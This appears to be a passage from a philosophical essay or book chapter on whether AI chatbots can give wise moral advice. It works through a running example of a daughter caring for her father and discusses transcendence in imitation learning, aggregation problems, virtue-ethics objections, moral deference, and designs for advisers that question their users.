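The way a language model picks its words can have an effect similar to holding a vote. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied when a model that learns only to imitate a group of people can outperform every one of them. They call this transcendence, and call the people experts regardless of their skill.

A model that imitates the group perfectly gives each answer as often as the group does, so its average score equals the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. To do better than the best expert, the model has to depart from the group's frequencies, which it can do through a setting called temperature. In the usual formula, the model raises the probability *p* of each possible continuation to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up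 to one. Zhang and colleagues print a slightly different formula, but in both, the probability of the most likely continuation approaches one as *T* approaches zero.

In the earlier example, 70 people call an act rude and 30 call it okay. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "rude" 70% of the time, rising to about 84% at 0.5 and 99.98% at 0.1. By then the minority view has practically disappeared, as it did when Delphi showed only its most likely verdict, but losing it is also what allows a model to be better than its sources.

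For example, suppose three advisers answer questions with four possible answers, in three fields: pensions, falls and family quarrels. Each adviser is always right in her own field and guesses at random in the other two, so she is right half the time overall. In any one field, one adviser knows the answer and two guess, so the correct answer gets half of their combined probability and each wrong answer gets a sixth. A model that copies these frequencies is also right half the time. A model at a temperature near zero picks the most probable answer, so it is always right in all three fields, while each adviser is always right in only one.

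Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where a player's rating measures skill. They took about a billion games played by people on the website Lichess between January and October 2023, and trained small models on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The training data included only the written moves and the results, not the rules or a view of the board. Each model then played 300 games against a chess program, and lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

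At a temperature of 0.001, the models that had learned from players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500, but they showed no such advantage at a temperature of 1. The improvement came mostly from a few positions. For the weakest group's model, the estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and they blunder in different ways, so at a low temperature the model avoids most of the blunders and keeps the sensible moves.

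The model that had learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the data lacked diversity, as the stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. They say a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player who makes random errors. Better players tend to share the mistakes they still make. They also say that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert would have thought of. Cancelling random errors in the opinions of the abolitionists' neighbours, for example, would not have supplied the argument they needed, which they had not accepted.

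Advice also differs from a chess move in length. A move takes a few characters, whereas a model writes advice one small piece of text at a time, and the most likely next piece may not belong to the most likely opinion. Of 100 imagined replies to the daughter, 40 might begin with "Resign" and 60 might tell her to stay, with 20 beginning "Stay", 20 "Keep" and 20 "Wait". A model that always chose the most likely first word would begin with "Resign" and give the minority's advice. The experiments also leave out preference training, which changes the probabilities before anyone samples from them.

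### Why shared moral errors would not cancel

The follow-up study by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, helps explain which parts of the result might apply to advice. The researchers invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts different mixtures of true and false beliefs about it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. They distinguish three ways a model can do better than its sources.

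Errors cancelled out, as in the chess experiment, and the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly even though each of the 100 experts knew only a fifth of the facts. This worked because the experts' false beliefs were random. If eighty people name many different wrong towns as somebody's birthplace, the twenty who are right still form the largest group. On a yes-or-no moral question, however, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. Even when there are many options, moral errors are seldom random, because people pick them up from the same parents, newspapers and laws.

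Sampling at a low temperature makes a shared error worse. If most writers assume that care falls to daughters, the answers leave out the question a minority would have asked about the daughter's brother.

Abreu and colleagues accept that people who lack expertise often share misconceptions, so they also studied a way for a model to become accurate that doesn't depend on errors being random. A model can learn mostly from the people who know a subject if those people write about it more than others do. In the experiment, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and each wrote mainly about what she knew. Its accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

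This argument is closer to Aristotle's shared dinner than to Condorcet's majority vote, and it is probably the better defence of chatbots as advisers. Nurses write a good deal about falls, and people who have looked after a parent post often on forums for carers, so a model may well have learned about those subjects from people who know them. It is less clear that good moral judges write more about morality than bad ones. Almost everyone has views on what children owe their parents, and the people who post them most often may just be the most certain.

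The remaining route is to combine knowledge that no single expert has in full. This would help the daughter if one writer knew how her pension scheme treats a career break and another knew how long recovery from a fall usually takes. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that needed two facts from different experts. The model answered 34% of them correctly, against 20% for a simple shortcut, and more than 60% when it could write out the intermediate fact first. These were small models working with invented facts, and the questions had definite answers. Even with both facts, the daughter would still have to decide how much each should count.

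### Who decides whose judgements count

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025), Baum and Slavkovik argue that developers who try to avoid disputes in moral philosophy by letting machines reflect what people collectively want only move the moral decision to an earlier stage. Before anyone can combine people's judgements, somebody has to decide whose judgements to include, how to collect and weigh them, and which procedure to use. Each of these decisions can change the result.

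Suppose that 100 people advise the daughter either to keep her job or to resign. Of the 40 who have cared for a parent, 30 say she should keep it. Of the 60 who haven't, 42 say she should resign. If everyone counts equally, resigning wins by 52 to 48. If each carer counts twice, keeping the job wins by 78 to 62. Arithmetic can't settle whether experience should count for more. Anyone who defends equal votes by appealing to fairness, or extra weight by appealing to Aristotle, is already making a moral argument.

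Combining considerations raises the same difficulty as combining people's opinions. Baum and Slavkovik illustrate it with a system that must decide whether to remove the wartime photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. Removing it protects a child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Keeping it does the reverse and also preserves public access. If the system counts the points in favour, keeping the picture wins by two to one. If any point against an option rules it out, the system can neither keep the picture nor remove it. They also cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. A developer must therefore decide which condition to give up.

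Some questions may not be for the group to decide. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that a person should have the final say on certain matters whatever others prefer, although he also showed that this can conflict with other plausible requirements. How the daughter spends the next ten years seems to be such a matter, as does whether her father accepts a carer, provided his mind is sound. Either of them could learn from a perfect poll, but neither would be bound to follow it.

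The best reply is that these decisions are unavoidable, whoever gives the advice. When the daughter rings her aunt rather than her priest, she also chooses whose judgement counts, so the objection gives no reason to prefer a single adviser. Moving a moral disagreement to the question of whose judgement counts can also be useful, since people who disagree about whether she should resign may agree that carers know something the rest of us don't. Baum and Slavkovik would keep aggregation, but they ask those who use it to state their assumptions, let others challenge them and stay ready to revise them.

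Chatbots do poorly by that standard. The daughter knows why she rang her aunt, but she doesn't know whose writing the chatbot's developer kept for training, whom it hired to compare answers, or whether any of these people had ever looked after a parent.

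## The view that only a virtuous adviser can give virtuous advice

Suppose a developer trained a chatbot only on the letters of twenty people whose friends all thought them wise, and its advice often went against what most people think. The objection about averages would not apply, but some philosophers and theologians would still deny that its advice was wise, because they think wisdom belongs to the person advising and that a chatbot can't have it. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, separates the two objections. He first complains that engineers often treat ethics as whatever most people believe, and cites the history of slavery against them. He then turns to a "deeper problem", which also affects projects that avoid this mistake.

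*How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become?* (Xu, 2024) states the view most directly. Xu calls moral advice virtuous insofar as it leads to right actions and helps people flourish, and adds that only a virtuous entity can give such advice, because virtue has to be a trait of the adviser. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. If the daughter and her father do well because she took two weeks' leave before deciding whether to resign, the advice to take leave meets Xu's definition, whoever gave it. His conclusion needs a further premise about what an adviser must have. Writers on his side have proposed a will, emotions, a kind of judgement that no program could contain, a life of one's own, and accountability for what one says.

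### A will with its own end

Xu discusses artificial moral advisers, particularly a design by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers that they call Socratic. Lara and Deckers reject machines that make moral decisions for people, because these leave the user passive. They also reject machines that work out a recommendation from the user's stated values, because the user would not see how those values led to the recommendation. Their own machine would question the solution that the user proposes. It might point out that the daughter has said both that her father is managing and that he cannot be left alone, or warn her that she has slept badly and should not decide tonight.

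Xu compares this machine with Aquinas's account of virtue. For Aquinas, a virtue is a habit, a lasting disposition that has become second nature and that a person acts on when she wills to. Some virtues only make a person able to do well, while those that make her actually do well, such as justice and charity, belong to the will. Xu argues that a machine can't have these virtues, however good its questions are, because it has no will.

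Virtues also aim at ends, and Aquinas holds that a person's final end is God. Xu argues that a machine's ends come from the people who design and use it. He borrows a distinction from Sarah Lumbreras between two ways of delegating a decision. We can hand it to someone who shares our values, or give instructions detailed enough to cover every possible situation. Xu thinks delegating to AI is the second kind. He concludes that the Socratic machine has at most "delegated virtues", though he thinks it could still help people become more virtuous in some circumstances.

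This describes a program with a prepared list of questions better than it describes a chatbot. Nobody wrote instructions for the daughter's case, and Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, which is closer to the first kind of delegation. The developer still chose the aims, but parents choose many of a child's aims too, and we don't call the grown child's virtues delegated. Xu could answer that an adult, unlike a machine, can adopt or reject those aims. The argument would then depend mainly on the premise about the will, and the point about where the aims came from would add little.

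Xu's remaining argument is purely theological. Aquinas holds that God gives people faith, hope and charity directly, that human standards can't measure these virtues, and that the other virtues need them to reach their final end. Xu infers that nobody could build these three virtues into a system made of measurable quantities. A reader who doesn't share the theology has no reason to accept this, and requiring these virtues would also disqualify many human advisers, including the daughter's aunt if she is an atheist.

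### Emotion

Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, works in the same tradition but begins with a definition of virtue that machines might meet. On this definition, which he calls thin, a virtue is a stable and reliable disposition to use some power well, which improves whatever has it. Tabaczek allows that a spelling program's learned ability to handle words missing from its dictionary could count as a virtue in this sense.

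Moral virtue is harder for a machine because it involves emotion. Aquinas distinguishes the two, since an emotion by itself is neither good nor bad, but he holds that a moral virtue produces pleasure or sorrow as well as good actions. A just person, for example, is glad to return a lost wallet. On the usual view, computers feel nothing, and Tabaczek thinks this may mean only human beings can have moral virtues.

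An adviser's feelings might matter because they prompt useful questions. The aunt might feel uneasy when her niece mentions the pension, and so ask what the niece would live on at seventy. If feelings matter for this reason, a chatbot that asked the same question without any unease would have made up for lacking them. Feelings might instead matter in themselves. Better questions then couldn't make up for their absence, but that absence wouldn't necessarily make the advice any worse.

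Tabaczek's more basic reason for his conclusion is that intellect, consciousness and free will are powers of an immaterial soul, and nothing purely material can produce them. He gives less weight to arguments from what AI can't yet do, because the field changes so fast. No advance in engineering would refute his own argument, but it will persuade only people who already accept this view of human beings. He notes that other philosophers, including some who think the mind is identical with the brain, reject human-like AI for different reasons.

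He is willing to speak of "machine-based" prudence. His example is a medical system that chooses a treatment for a particular patient using information about her and what she needs to flourish. He mentions similar compromises by other writers. Derek Schuurman says that programs that imitate human virtues have "virtue-by-proxy", and Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp hold that AI can behave virtuously without being virtuous.

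These compromises leave out what Aristotle thought separates a just person from someone who merely does just acts. In a note, Tabaczek quotes Aristotle as saying that we can judge a craftsman's work by the product alone, but that a just person must also act from a firm and unchanging character.

Much of the disagreement about virtuous advice arises because people use the word "advice" for both a recommendation and the act of giving it. A recommendation is a product, as in a craft, and the daughter can examine it without knowing where it came from. Giving it is an action, and to judge that, Aristotle would want to know about the agent.

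### Judgement that no program contains

Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine without feelings could learn from a large set of admirable decisions to behave as a person of good habits would, so their case doesn't depend on emotion. The chatbot that learned from twenty wise letter-writers would be a machine of this kind. They deny that such a machine would have phronesis, because they think phronesis is neither following rules nor generalising from past cases. The rule "do what a practically wise person would do" doesn't help anyone who can't already tell what that is.

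They think the difficulty lies in ranking conflicting values. Engineers might train a system on examples of respect for persons and on examples of fairness. When the two values conflict, the system needs a way to decide between them. A third set of examples might settle it, but then something has to decide whether that set applies to the case at hand.

Groff and Symons use a deliberately minor case as one of their examples. A man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, and then gets the chance to see Primus, a band he has wanted to hear live all his life. The concert is far enough away that he would have to stay overnight. Groff and Symons think that at least some people would forgive him for breaking the promise, but expect a machine to behave like a strict adolescent who insists that a promise is a promise.

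Unlike the arguments from will and emotion, this argument implies that the advice itself will go wrong in unusual cases, so evidence could count against it. A chatbot that kept ranking such considerations sensibly in those cases would weaken the argument, although Groff and Symons could reply that it did so only because it had been trained on similar cases.

Groff and Symons's claim that machines can't have phronesis even in principle is harder to test, because they define phronesis as a power that nobody could turn into a program. The question is then whether people have such a power. They argue that anyone who believes in phronesis must give up the idea that everything agents do comes down to regular sequences of events, including merely probable ones. Someone who thinks brains work by such regularities will conclude either that nobody has phronesis in this sense, or that a program could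 in principle match what wise people do.

### A life behind the words

Sparrow's main example resembles the daughter's situation. Adam's father, Zack, a moral philosopher, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another ten years in worse health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam downloads an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of professional ethicists would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

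Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam foolish and shallow. He contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide what is wrong with his car. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow. Any competent person could do Brian's sum for him and get the same answer. Adam's decision is his own in a way that the sum is not, and if he comes to regret it, he will regret what he did to his father rather than the app's reasoning.

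Adam's behaviour is an extreme case of moral deference, which means accepting a moral judgement because an adviser gives it, without seeing the reasons for oneself. This part of the argument applies to human advisers too, since Adam would hardly look better if he had phoned a wise uncle, done as he was told and slept just as soundly.

Sparrow's other claim does distinguish machines from uncles. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that the weight of moral advice depends partly on who gives it. Some people have something to say about a subject because of how they have lived and how seriously they speak, while others can use the same words without having anything to say. This is why a remark can be profound from an admirable person and banal on a tea towel. We also judge people by their faces and voices. A machine has no such life and no expressive body, so Sparrow thinks that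 we cannot tell a wise machine from a foolish one, and that neither word applies to machines. At most, a machine can advise us as a book does, by suggesting ways to think about the problem.

The claim about life histories is plausible for some of what the aunt might say. "You will be angry with him by Christmas, and then ashamed of it" means more from someone who has been through it. The claim is less plausible for the suggestion that the daughter find out whether she could return to her job after a career break, which would be good advice from anybody.

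Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, put more weight on accountability. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something commits the speaker to defending it and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave hasn't understood what the words commit him to. A parrot that squawks "that is red" at red things may be reliable, but it isn't claiming anything. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawks, because nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it produces. They conclude that its outputs can't justify a belief or an action unless a person vouches for them.

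They accept that someone who has watched the parrot for long enough can infer that something red is nearby. By the same reasoning, the daughter could treat a chatbot's reply as evidence if she had grounds for thinking it reliable, but she would be responsible for relying on it.

This argument applies to advice about pensions as much as to moral advice, so it isn't specifically about wisdom. It also allows for a remedy, since Sparrow and Flenady say that a suitably placed person could vouch for a machine. They say she might not have to explain how it works if she had seen over time that it was reliable. If a social worker read the chatbot's reply and stood behind it, the daughter would have someone to hold to account, even though the model would have no more will, feeling or experience than before.

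### Judging advice by its content

But people take good advice from sources that have no character, such as proverbs. Nobody knows who first said "look before you leap", and the daughter would lose nothing by following it.

In Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022), the ethicist Nikolaj Møller answers Sparrow with counterexamples. Readers judge the wisdom and compassion of writers they have never seen. A paralysed veteran who speaks through a machine can give moral advice that deserves attention. Møller also imagines Henry, a devout Christian who is an excellent judge of Christian morality but stutters and is too shy to advise anyone outside his family. Henry doesn't speak with authority, but people who know how well he judges have good reason to follow his advice. Møller concludes that good judgement is what matters, and that moral authority is relevant only because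 people who have it usually judge well.

The examples show that an adviser doesn't need an expressive face or an impressive manner. They are weaker evidence against the claim that an adviser must have lived a life, because Henry, the veteran and the authors have all lived one. Møller himself lists relevant moral experience as one of two credentials for a good moral judge, and says that we learn morality largely by acting and seeing what follows. A chatbot lacks that kind of experience, even if it has learned from many descriptions of it. His other credential is freedom from distorting influences such as racial bias. A chatbot may do better there in some cases because, unlike the daughter's brother, it doesn't stand to inherit the father's house. But it may have absorbed the prejudices of the people who wrote its training text.

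The proverb is a better counterexample because it has no known author, but another proverb, "He who hesitates is lost", gives the opposite advice, and somebody has to decide which of the two suits the daughter. She makes that choice herself when she consults a proverb or a book, whereas a chatbot that tells her to wait makes it for her. Sparrow's comparison with books therefore understates what a chatbot does, and a defence of books and proverbs doesn't automatically extend to chatbots.

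In *Implementing Wisdom. Machines, Phronesis, and the Good Life*, Russo (2026) takes a position between the two sides. He holds that morality concerns a person's whole life rather than particular actions or skills. He argues that machine learning can help us understand and use practical judgement, but only if we have developed our own wisdom in the meantime. This seems right for proverbs, which help most when the person using them can already tell which one fits.

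### Anthropic's aim and the Catholic response

Other people would rather try to build a wise adviser than do without one. Some researchers use the term "artificial phronesis" for methods meant to give a machine practical wisdom. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent", according to Claude's constitution, which puts ethical practice ahead of ethical theory.

In March 2026, Father Jean Gové, who coordinates a Vatican research group on AI, read passages from the document to a conference of Dominican friars and Catholic philosophers in Rome. Mares reports in *Can AI be a tool for virtue?* that the audience laughed. Gové told them that Anthropic was doing more about ethics and safety than comparable companies. But he objected that the document doesn't define the good, rank different goods, or name an end at which good actions aim. He said that Thomists would not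 call Claude virtuous, and that he hoped the guidelines made it a safer tool.

Other speakers were more critical. Father Alejandro Crosthwaite said that "virtue is not correct output" and argued that a language model predicts text without deliberating, willing or grasping the good. The philosopher Angela Knobel worried mainly about chatbots replacing teachers and friends. Sister Catherine Droste was concerned about people absorbed in their devices, but acknowledged that AI can supply information that helps a person be prudent.

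Gové's complaint about definitions has some merit. If the document doesn't define "good", the model has to get the meaning partly from its raters and its pretraining text, and so partly from common opinion. But if Anthropic defined the word, it would be imposing one disputed account of the good on users who hold many others. The aunt probably couldn't define it either. A Thomist would say that she doesn't need to, as long as she wants the good for her niece, and would deny that a model can want anything.

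Neither the company's statement of its aims nor the audience's laughter is evidence about the quality of Claude's advice.

### A sound answer that nobody wise had given

Suppose the daughter's aunt and a chatbot both recommend the two weeks' leave, in the same words, and it is the best plan. The recommendation is equally good whoever makes it, so good advice doesn't need a virtuous adviser. The thesis holds only for the act of advising, and there it is true almost by definition, because an act is virtuous in Aristotle's demanding sense only if the person doing it is virtuous.

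The chatbot's version would still lack the aunt's affection, and the daughter may value the phone call more than the recommendation. The aunt is also accountable for her advice. If the fortnight goes badly, the daughter can tell her so, and the aunt may be sorry and offer to take some of the weekends. A chatbot can write an apology, but as far as anyone knows it has nothing at stake. The aunt's affection and accountability matter a great deal to the daughter, but the plan is no worse without them.

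The adviser's character matters more once the daughter has a second question to ask. If the aunt recommended leave because she saw what was important, she would have recommended something else had the father's memory been failing, and she will probably see what is important next month too. The chatbot's answer might have been right by luck. An adviser's aims matter for the same reason. If the daughter's brother recommended leave because it suited him, she would be unwise to consult him again.

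She therefore needs an adviser with a steady tendency to notice what matters and to aim at her good and her father's. This is close to Tabaczek's thin definition of virtue. Whether a chatbot has such a tendency depends on how it behaves across many cases, and we can investigate that without first agreeing about the soul. Sparrow denies that we can calculate anyone's reliability as a moral adviser. Nobody keeps a tally of the aunt's successes, but people do stop asking relatives whose advice keeps turning out badly.

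How much the source matters also depends on what the daughter does with the answer. The chatbot might explain that resigning is hard to undo, that taking a fortnight's leave is not, and that she hasn't yet asked her father what he wants. She can check each of these points against what she knows. If she does, it matters much less who made them. If she defers, she relies entirely on the source, and she knows far less about the chatbot than about her aunt. Even if she checks every point, she may miss a consideration that the reply left out.

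She could read the reply to her aunt. If the aunt thought it sensible and was willing to say so, a person would be vouching for the advice, as Sparrow and Flenady require. Or the aunt might say that two weeks is about as long as he could pretend to be coping.

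## The view that advice should be judged by what it does to the user's own judgement

Over the next few years the daughter will face more decisions about her father, such as whether he can keep driving and what to say to her brother about the cost of carers. She could ask a chatbot about each decision and follow its advice, and all of that advice could be sound. Some philosophers think she might still be worse off, because she would have had so little practice judging for herself. They think good advice should leave the recipient at least as able to decide the next case.

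### How judgement could weaken while decisions improve

The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argue that even if developers removed the bias from AI systems and the systems' decisions became fairer than ours, we could still lose our practical wisdom. Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, reconstructs their argument from Aristotle's view that the distinctive work of human beings is to reason well. Reasoning well about what to do takes practical wisdom, and people acquire the virtues by exercising it repeatedly. Having and using the virtues is part of living well. When AI systems take over decisions about hiring, loans or the allocation of resources, the people who used to make them lose that practice, and with it part of a good life.

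The daughter, for example, has to learn when her father's "no" means no. She learns this by guessing, acting on the guess and seeing how he reacts. If a chatbot interprets his refusals for her, she may act correctly every time without learning to interpret them herself.

The argument combines a prediction with a claim about what makes a life good. The prediction is that people who hand over decisions get worse at making them, and evidence could refute it. The claim about a good life doesn't depend on that evidence, because Aristotle would say that the daughter was missing something if she never used her judgement, even if it stayed sharp. A reader who doubts that human beings have a distinctive work can reject this claim and still accept the prediction, since most skills need practice.

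*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) compares the loss of moral skill with the way drivers who rely on navigation apps learn their way around more slowly. A driver may not mind, because reading maps is only a means of getting somewhere and she can spend the time learning something else. Landes and colleagues think no other skill could make up for losing the ability to make moral judgements.

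The comparison suggests that judgement could weaken, but not by how much. Unlike a navigation app, a chatbot can give reasons for its recommendation. The effect also depends on what the daughter would have done otherwise. If she would have put off the question of his driving until he had an accident, asking a chatbot may lead her to deliberate more than she would have alone.

### Whether to defer to an adviser that judges better

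One objection is that the daughter's practice may harm her father. If a chatbot judged better than she does, it would be hard to justify letting her learn from mistakes that could make him fall again.

Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku consider the hardest form of this challenge, a superintelligent system that has no technical flaws and poses no danger to humanity. As Yang explains, they answer that we should heed such a system without deferring to it, which means paying careful attention to its opinion while keeping control of the decision. The daughter might write down what she thinks about her father's driving before she asks the system, compare the two answers, and try to find out why they differ.

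But heeding advice, rather than always following it, can make a user less accurate if the adviser is much better than she is. Suppose she is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, the adviser is right about 95%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 32% of questions, and the adviser will be right in 89% of those disagreements. If she always follows the adviser, she will be right 95% of the time. If she sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, her accuracy falls to 82.5%. She can do better than the adviser only if she is good at spotting its mistakes.

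Someone who heeds a far better adviser therefore usually reaches the same decision as someone who defers, but does more work to get there. The work might still be worthwhile, because it gives the daughter the practice that Eisikovits and Feldman want to protect. The case for heeding is stronger with today's chatbots, because she has no figure for their accuracy on questions like hers and they have only the information she has typed.

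### Whether responsibility keeps people thinking

Yang, writing in an undergraduate philosophy journal, goes further than Tsai and Ku and argues that advanced moral advisers could make people wiser. The argument starts from Aristotle's view that a person is responsible for an act only if he controls it and knows what he is doing. Yang thinks a sufficiently advanced machine could have the required control, since it could compare options and object to a bad instruction. But it would lack the required knowledge, because seeing what matters morally depends partly on feelings such as pity and shame. Blaming the machine would also be pointless, since rebooting a server does not acknowledge a victim. People would therefore remain responsible for acting on its advice, and Yang expects this to keep them thinking.

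If they do keep thinking, Yang sees two benefits. A hospital committee that allocates organs could have the machine compile medical records and estimate survival, and spend its own time deciding how to weigh length against quality of life. Whenever the committee disagreed with the machine, the members would also have to work out whether they or the machine had made the mistake.

The weak point is the assumption that responsible people stay engaged. Landes and colleagues mention people who used language models to write legal briefs and filed them without checking their accuracy. A lawyer is answerable for what he files, but that didn't make these people check. Yang considers a similar worry, which the philosopher Albert Borgmann illustrated with a tired person who knows that a walk would be refreshing but settles in front of the television. Yang replies that moral decisions have higher stakes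 than an evening's exercise. But high stakes can also make people keener to hand a decision over. If the daughter dreads having to blame herself, "the chatbot told me to" will be a tempting excuse, even though it wouldn't be a valid one.

The groundwork is also harder to separate from the judgement in her case than in the committee's. Aristotle thought that a large part of practical wisdom was grasping particulars, such as how serious the falls were, so finding this out may be part of the judgement even if it looks like groundwork. Yang accepts that routine tasks can build judgement and would limit children's reliance on these advisers. Yang says adults can return to the tasks whenever they feel out of practice, but this assumes that they would notice when they were.

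Yang also calculates that a machine that is right 95% of the time at each step would complete five steps without error about 77% of the time, and ten steps less than 60% of the time. Yang argues from this that people should keep authority over important decisions. But the same multiplication applies to people. Someone who is right 90% of the time at each step would complete ten steps without error about 35% of the time. The calculation supports checking each step more than it supports preferring a human decision-maker.

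### Why moral deference seems troubling

We are comfortable deferring to others about history and physics. Hardly anyone has checked who the last Byzantine emperor was or why the sky is blue. But some philosophers are troubled by deferring to others on moral questions, even when the adviser is reliable, and Landes and colleagues bring together several of their reasons.

Alison Hills's reason concerns the difference between knowing that something is wrong and understanding why. Suppose the daughter accepts on her aunt's authority that she mustn't lie to her father by saying that his doctor insists on a carer. She may know that this lie would be wrong, but if she doesn't understand why, she may see nothing wrong with introducing the carer to him as a cleaner. Understanding carries over to new cases, and Hills argues that other people can't simply give it to us, because we have to connect the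 reasons to the conclusion ourselves.

Other philosophers are concerned with character. Landes and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes vegan only because a philosopher friend says it is right. Her behaviour is good, but it doesn't come from any appreciation of what is wrong with eating meat. Robert Howell argues that deferring in this way stops people from developing virtues of their own, and Roger Crisp argues that it conflicts with practical wisdom.

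Iskra Fileva thinks the main problem concerns what we owe to one another. A community works out its moral views together, and someone who never uses her own judgement relies on everyone else's efforts. Fileva also thinks people are more likely to find the moral truth by working on it together than by deferring to an authority. If millions of people deferred to the same model, their agreement would add no more evidence than the agreement of a hundred judges who copied one colleague.

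These arguments identify real drawbacks of deferring, but they don't show that deferring is always wrong. Suppose the daughter is exhausted and furious with her father, and knows that she judges him harshly in that state. Taking her aunt's word that he is frightened rather than selfish may be the most conscientious thing she can do that evening. She would be using her judgement about her own limits and about whom to trust. Hills's argument gives her a reason to look for the explanation later, but not to act on a worse judgement in the meantime. Fileva herself objects to deference in many cases, but not all. This defence is much less convincing for someone who defers for years and never looks for the reasons.

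### Advisers that question the user

Landes and colleagues want designers to build advisers that people can learn from without deferring to them. In their example, Rahij and his colleague Sonja are deciding whether to go for a walk, and Rahij notices that it is raining. He can tell Sonja, who then takes his word for it, or he can point at the window and let her see for herself. An "authority machine" gives moral advice for the user to accept, much as Sonja accepts Rahij's word about the rain. An "inspiration machine" points something out to the user and leaves her to reach her own conclusion.

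Someone who points something out doesn't have to be an expert, or even sincere. In another example, Rahij habitually teases Sonja that the statistics in her new paper are wrong. He doesn't know whether they are, but the joke makes her think back over her draft and find a real mistake. Similarly, a chatbot with no will, feelings or experience could prompt the daughter to notice that she has never asked her father what he is afraid of.

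Landes and colleagues use the distinction to compare designs that other philosophers have proposed:

- The most extreme design is a machine that makes moral decisions for people. If it stopped working, they would be no better at deciding than before.
- Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen propose an adviser that bases its recommendations on the user's own ranking of values and warns her when something about her state or surroundings may be impairing her judgement. It gives her no reason to question the ranking. If the daughter had put duty to parents first, it might tell her to resign, and she might mistake this for the voice of her conscience.
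- The Socratic adviser of Lara and Deckers would supply relevant facts as well as question the user, and once she had decided, it could describe how other people had carried out similar decisions.
- A design called iSAGE, from Alberto Giubilini and colleagues, is a language model adjusted to one person's ethical views and past decisions. It might remind the daughter that she once advised a friend in the same position to keep working, and so lead her to ask what has changed.

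Landes and colleagues prefer the last two, but recognise that asking questions is not enough. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is an instruction in the form of a question. And a flat statement can make someone think if she treats it as a claim to test. An inspiration machine therefore works only if the user takes its suggestions seriously enough to think about them, but not so seriously that she simply adopts them. Designers can encourage this attitude but can't guarantee it, and Landes and colleagues admit that people usually expect an assistant to make choices easier.

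Their case also has a gap, because they count a change as moral enhancement only if it improves a person's motives, but most of their argument is about understanding. The daughter might come to understand her father's fears perfectly and still put off ringing him. Aquinas called the step of acting on a judgement "command", and a good question won't necessarily get her to take it.

Questions are also the wrong response to some messages. If her father is on the floor and she asks whether to call an ambulance, the chatbot should tell her to call one.

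### Using a chatbot to practise answering objections

Kudina, Ballsun-Stanton and Alfano (2025), in *The use of large language models as scaffolds for proleptic reasoning*, describe a way of using chatbots that doesn't require a specially built adviser. Proleptic reasoning means anticipating objections to a view, stating them fairly and answering them. A student writes an argument, asks a chatbot for objections, decides which of them succeed, and revises the argument. The paper borrows an image from Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates says that true opinions run away unless we tie them down by working out the reason for them. The daughter could write "I should keep my job because he is managing" and ask for the strongest replies. She might find that her only evidence that he was managing was that he said so.

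Repeating common opinion is an advantage here. Kudina and colleagues point out that a system that predicts likely text is well suited to producing common objections, and John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor Mill thought people should be able to answer at least those. But the model may miss an objection that few people would raise, such as that her plan leaves her brother with nothing to do. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users would also be a poor source of objections unless she explicitly asked for them.

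Even the model's mistakes can be useful if the student has to find them. Ballsun-Stanton tells students to think of ChatGPT as a drunk tutor who always sounds authoritative and is usually correct. In classes at TU Delft and Yale, Kudina had students use language models to prepare for a debate on whether AI should support decisions about social benefits. The students prepared for their classmates' counterarguments and in many cases noticed that the model had invented academic references.

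The results depended on how much work students put in. Some of Ballsun-Stanton's students, who used the models to produce better work, reported spending more time on their assignments than before. But in a colleague's critical thinking class, many low-effort submissions had the same structure and flaws because the students had given the free version of ChatGPT nearly identical prompts. Kudina and colleagues don't treat their examples as conclusive and call for formal evaluation.

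They also think that people need a lot of background knowledge to use chatbots well, much as children should learn arithmetic before they use calculators. This is a problem for the daughter, who has never looked after a parent. She can check a chatbot's claim about her pension against the scheme's rules, but she has much less to help her judge a claim that her father will be grateful in a year.

### What experiments have measured

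Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with a model can change people's moral outlook in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They made two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as the rule against harming people, and the other argued for whatever would have the best overall consequences.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models, chosen at random, and then made a final judgement. Two weeks later, they judged the dilemmas again without a model. The second experiment involved 274 people in the United States. Some discussed the dilemmas with one of the models, and a control group judged them alone.

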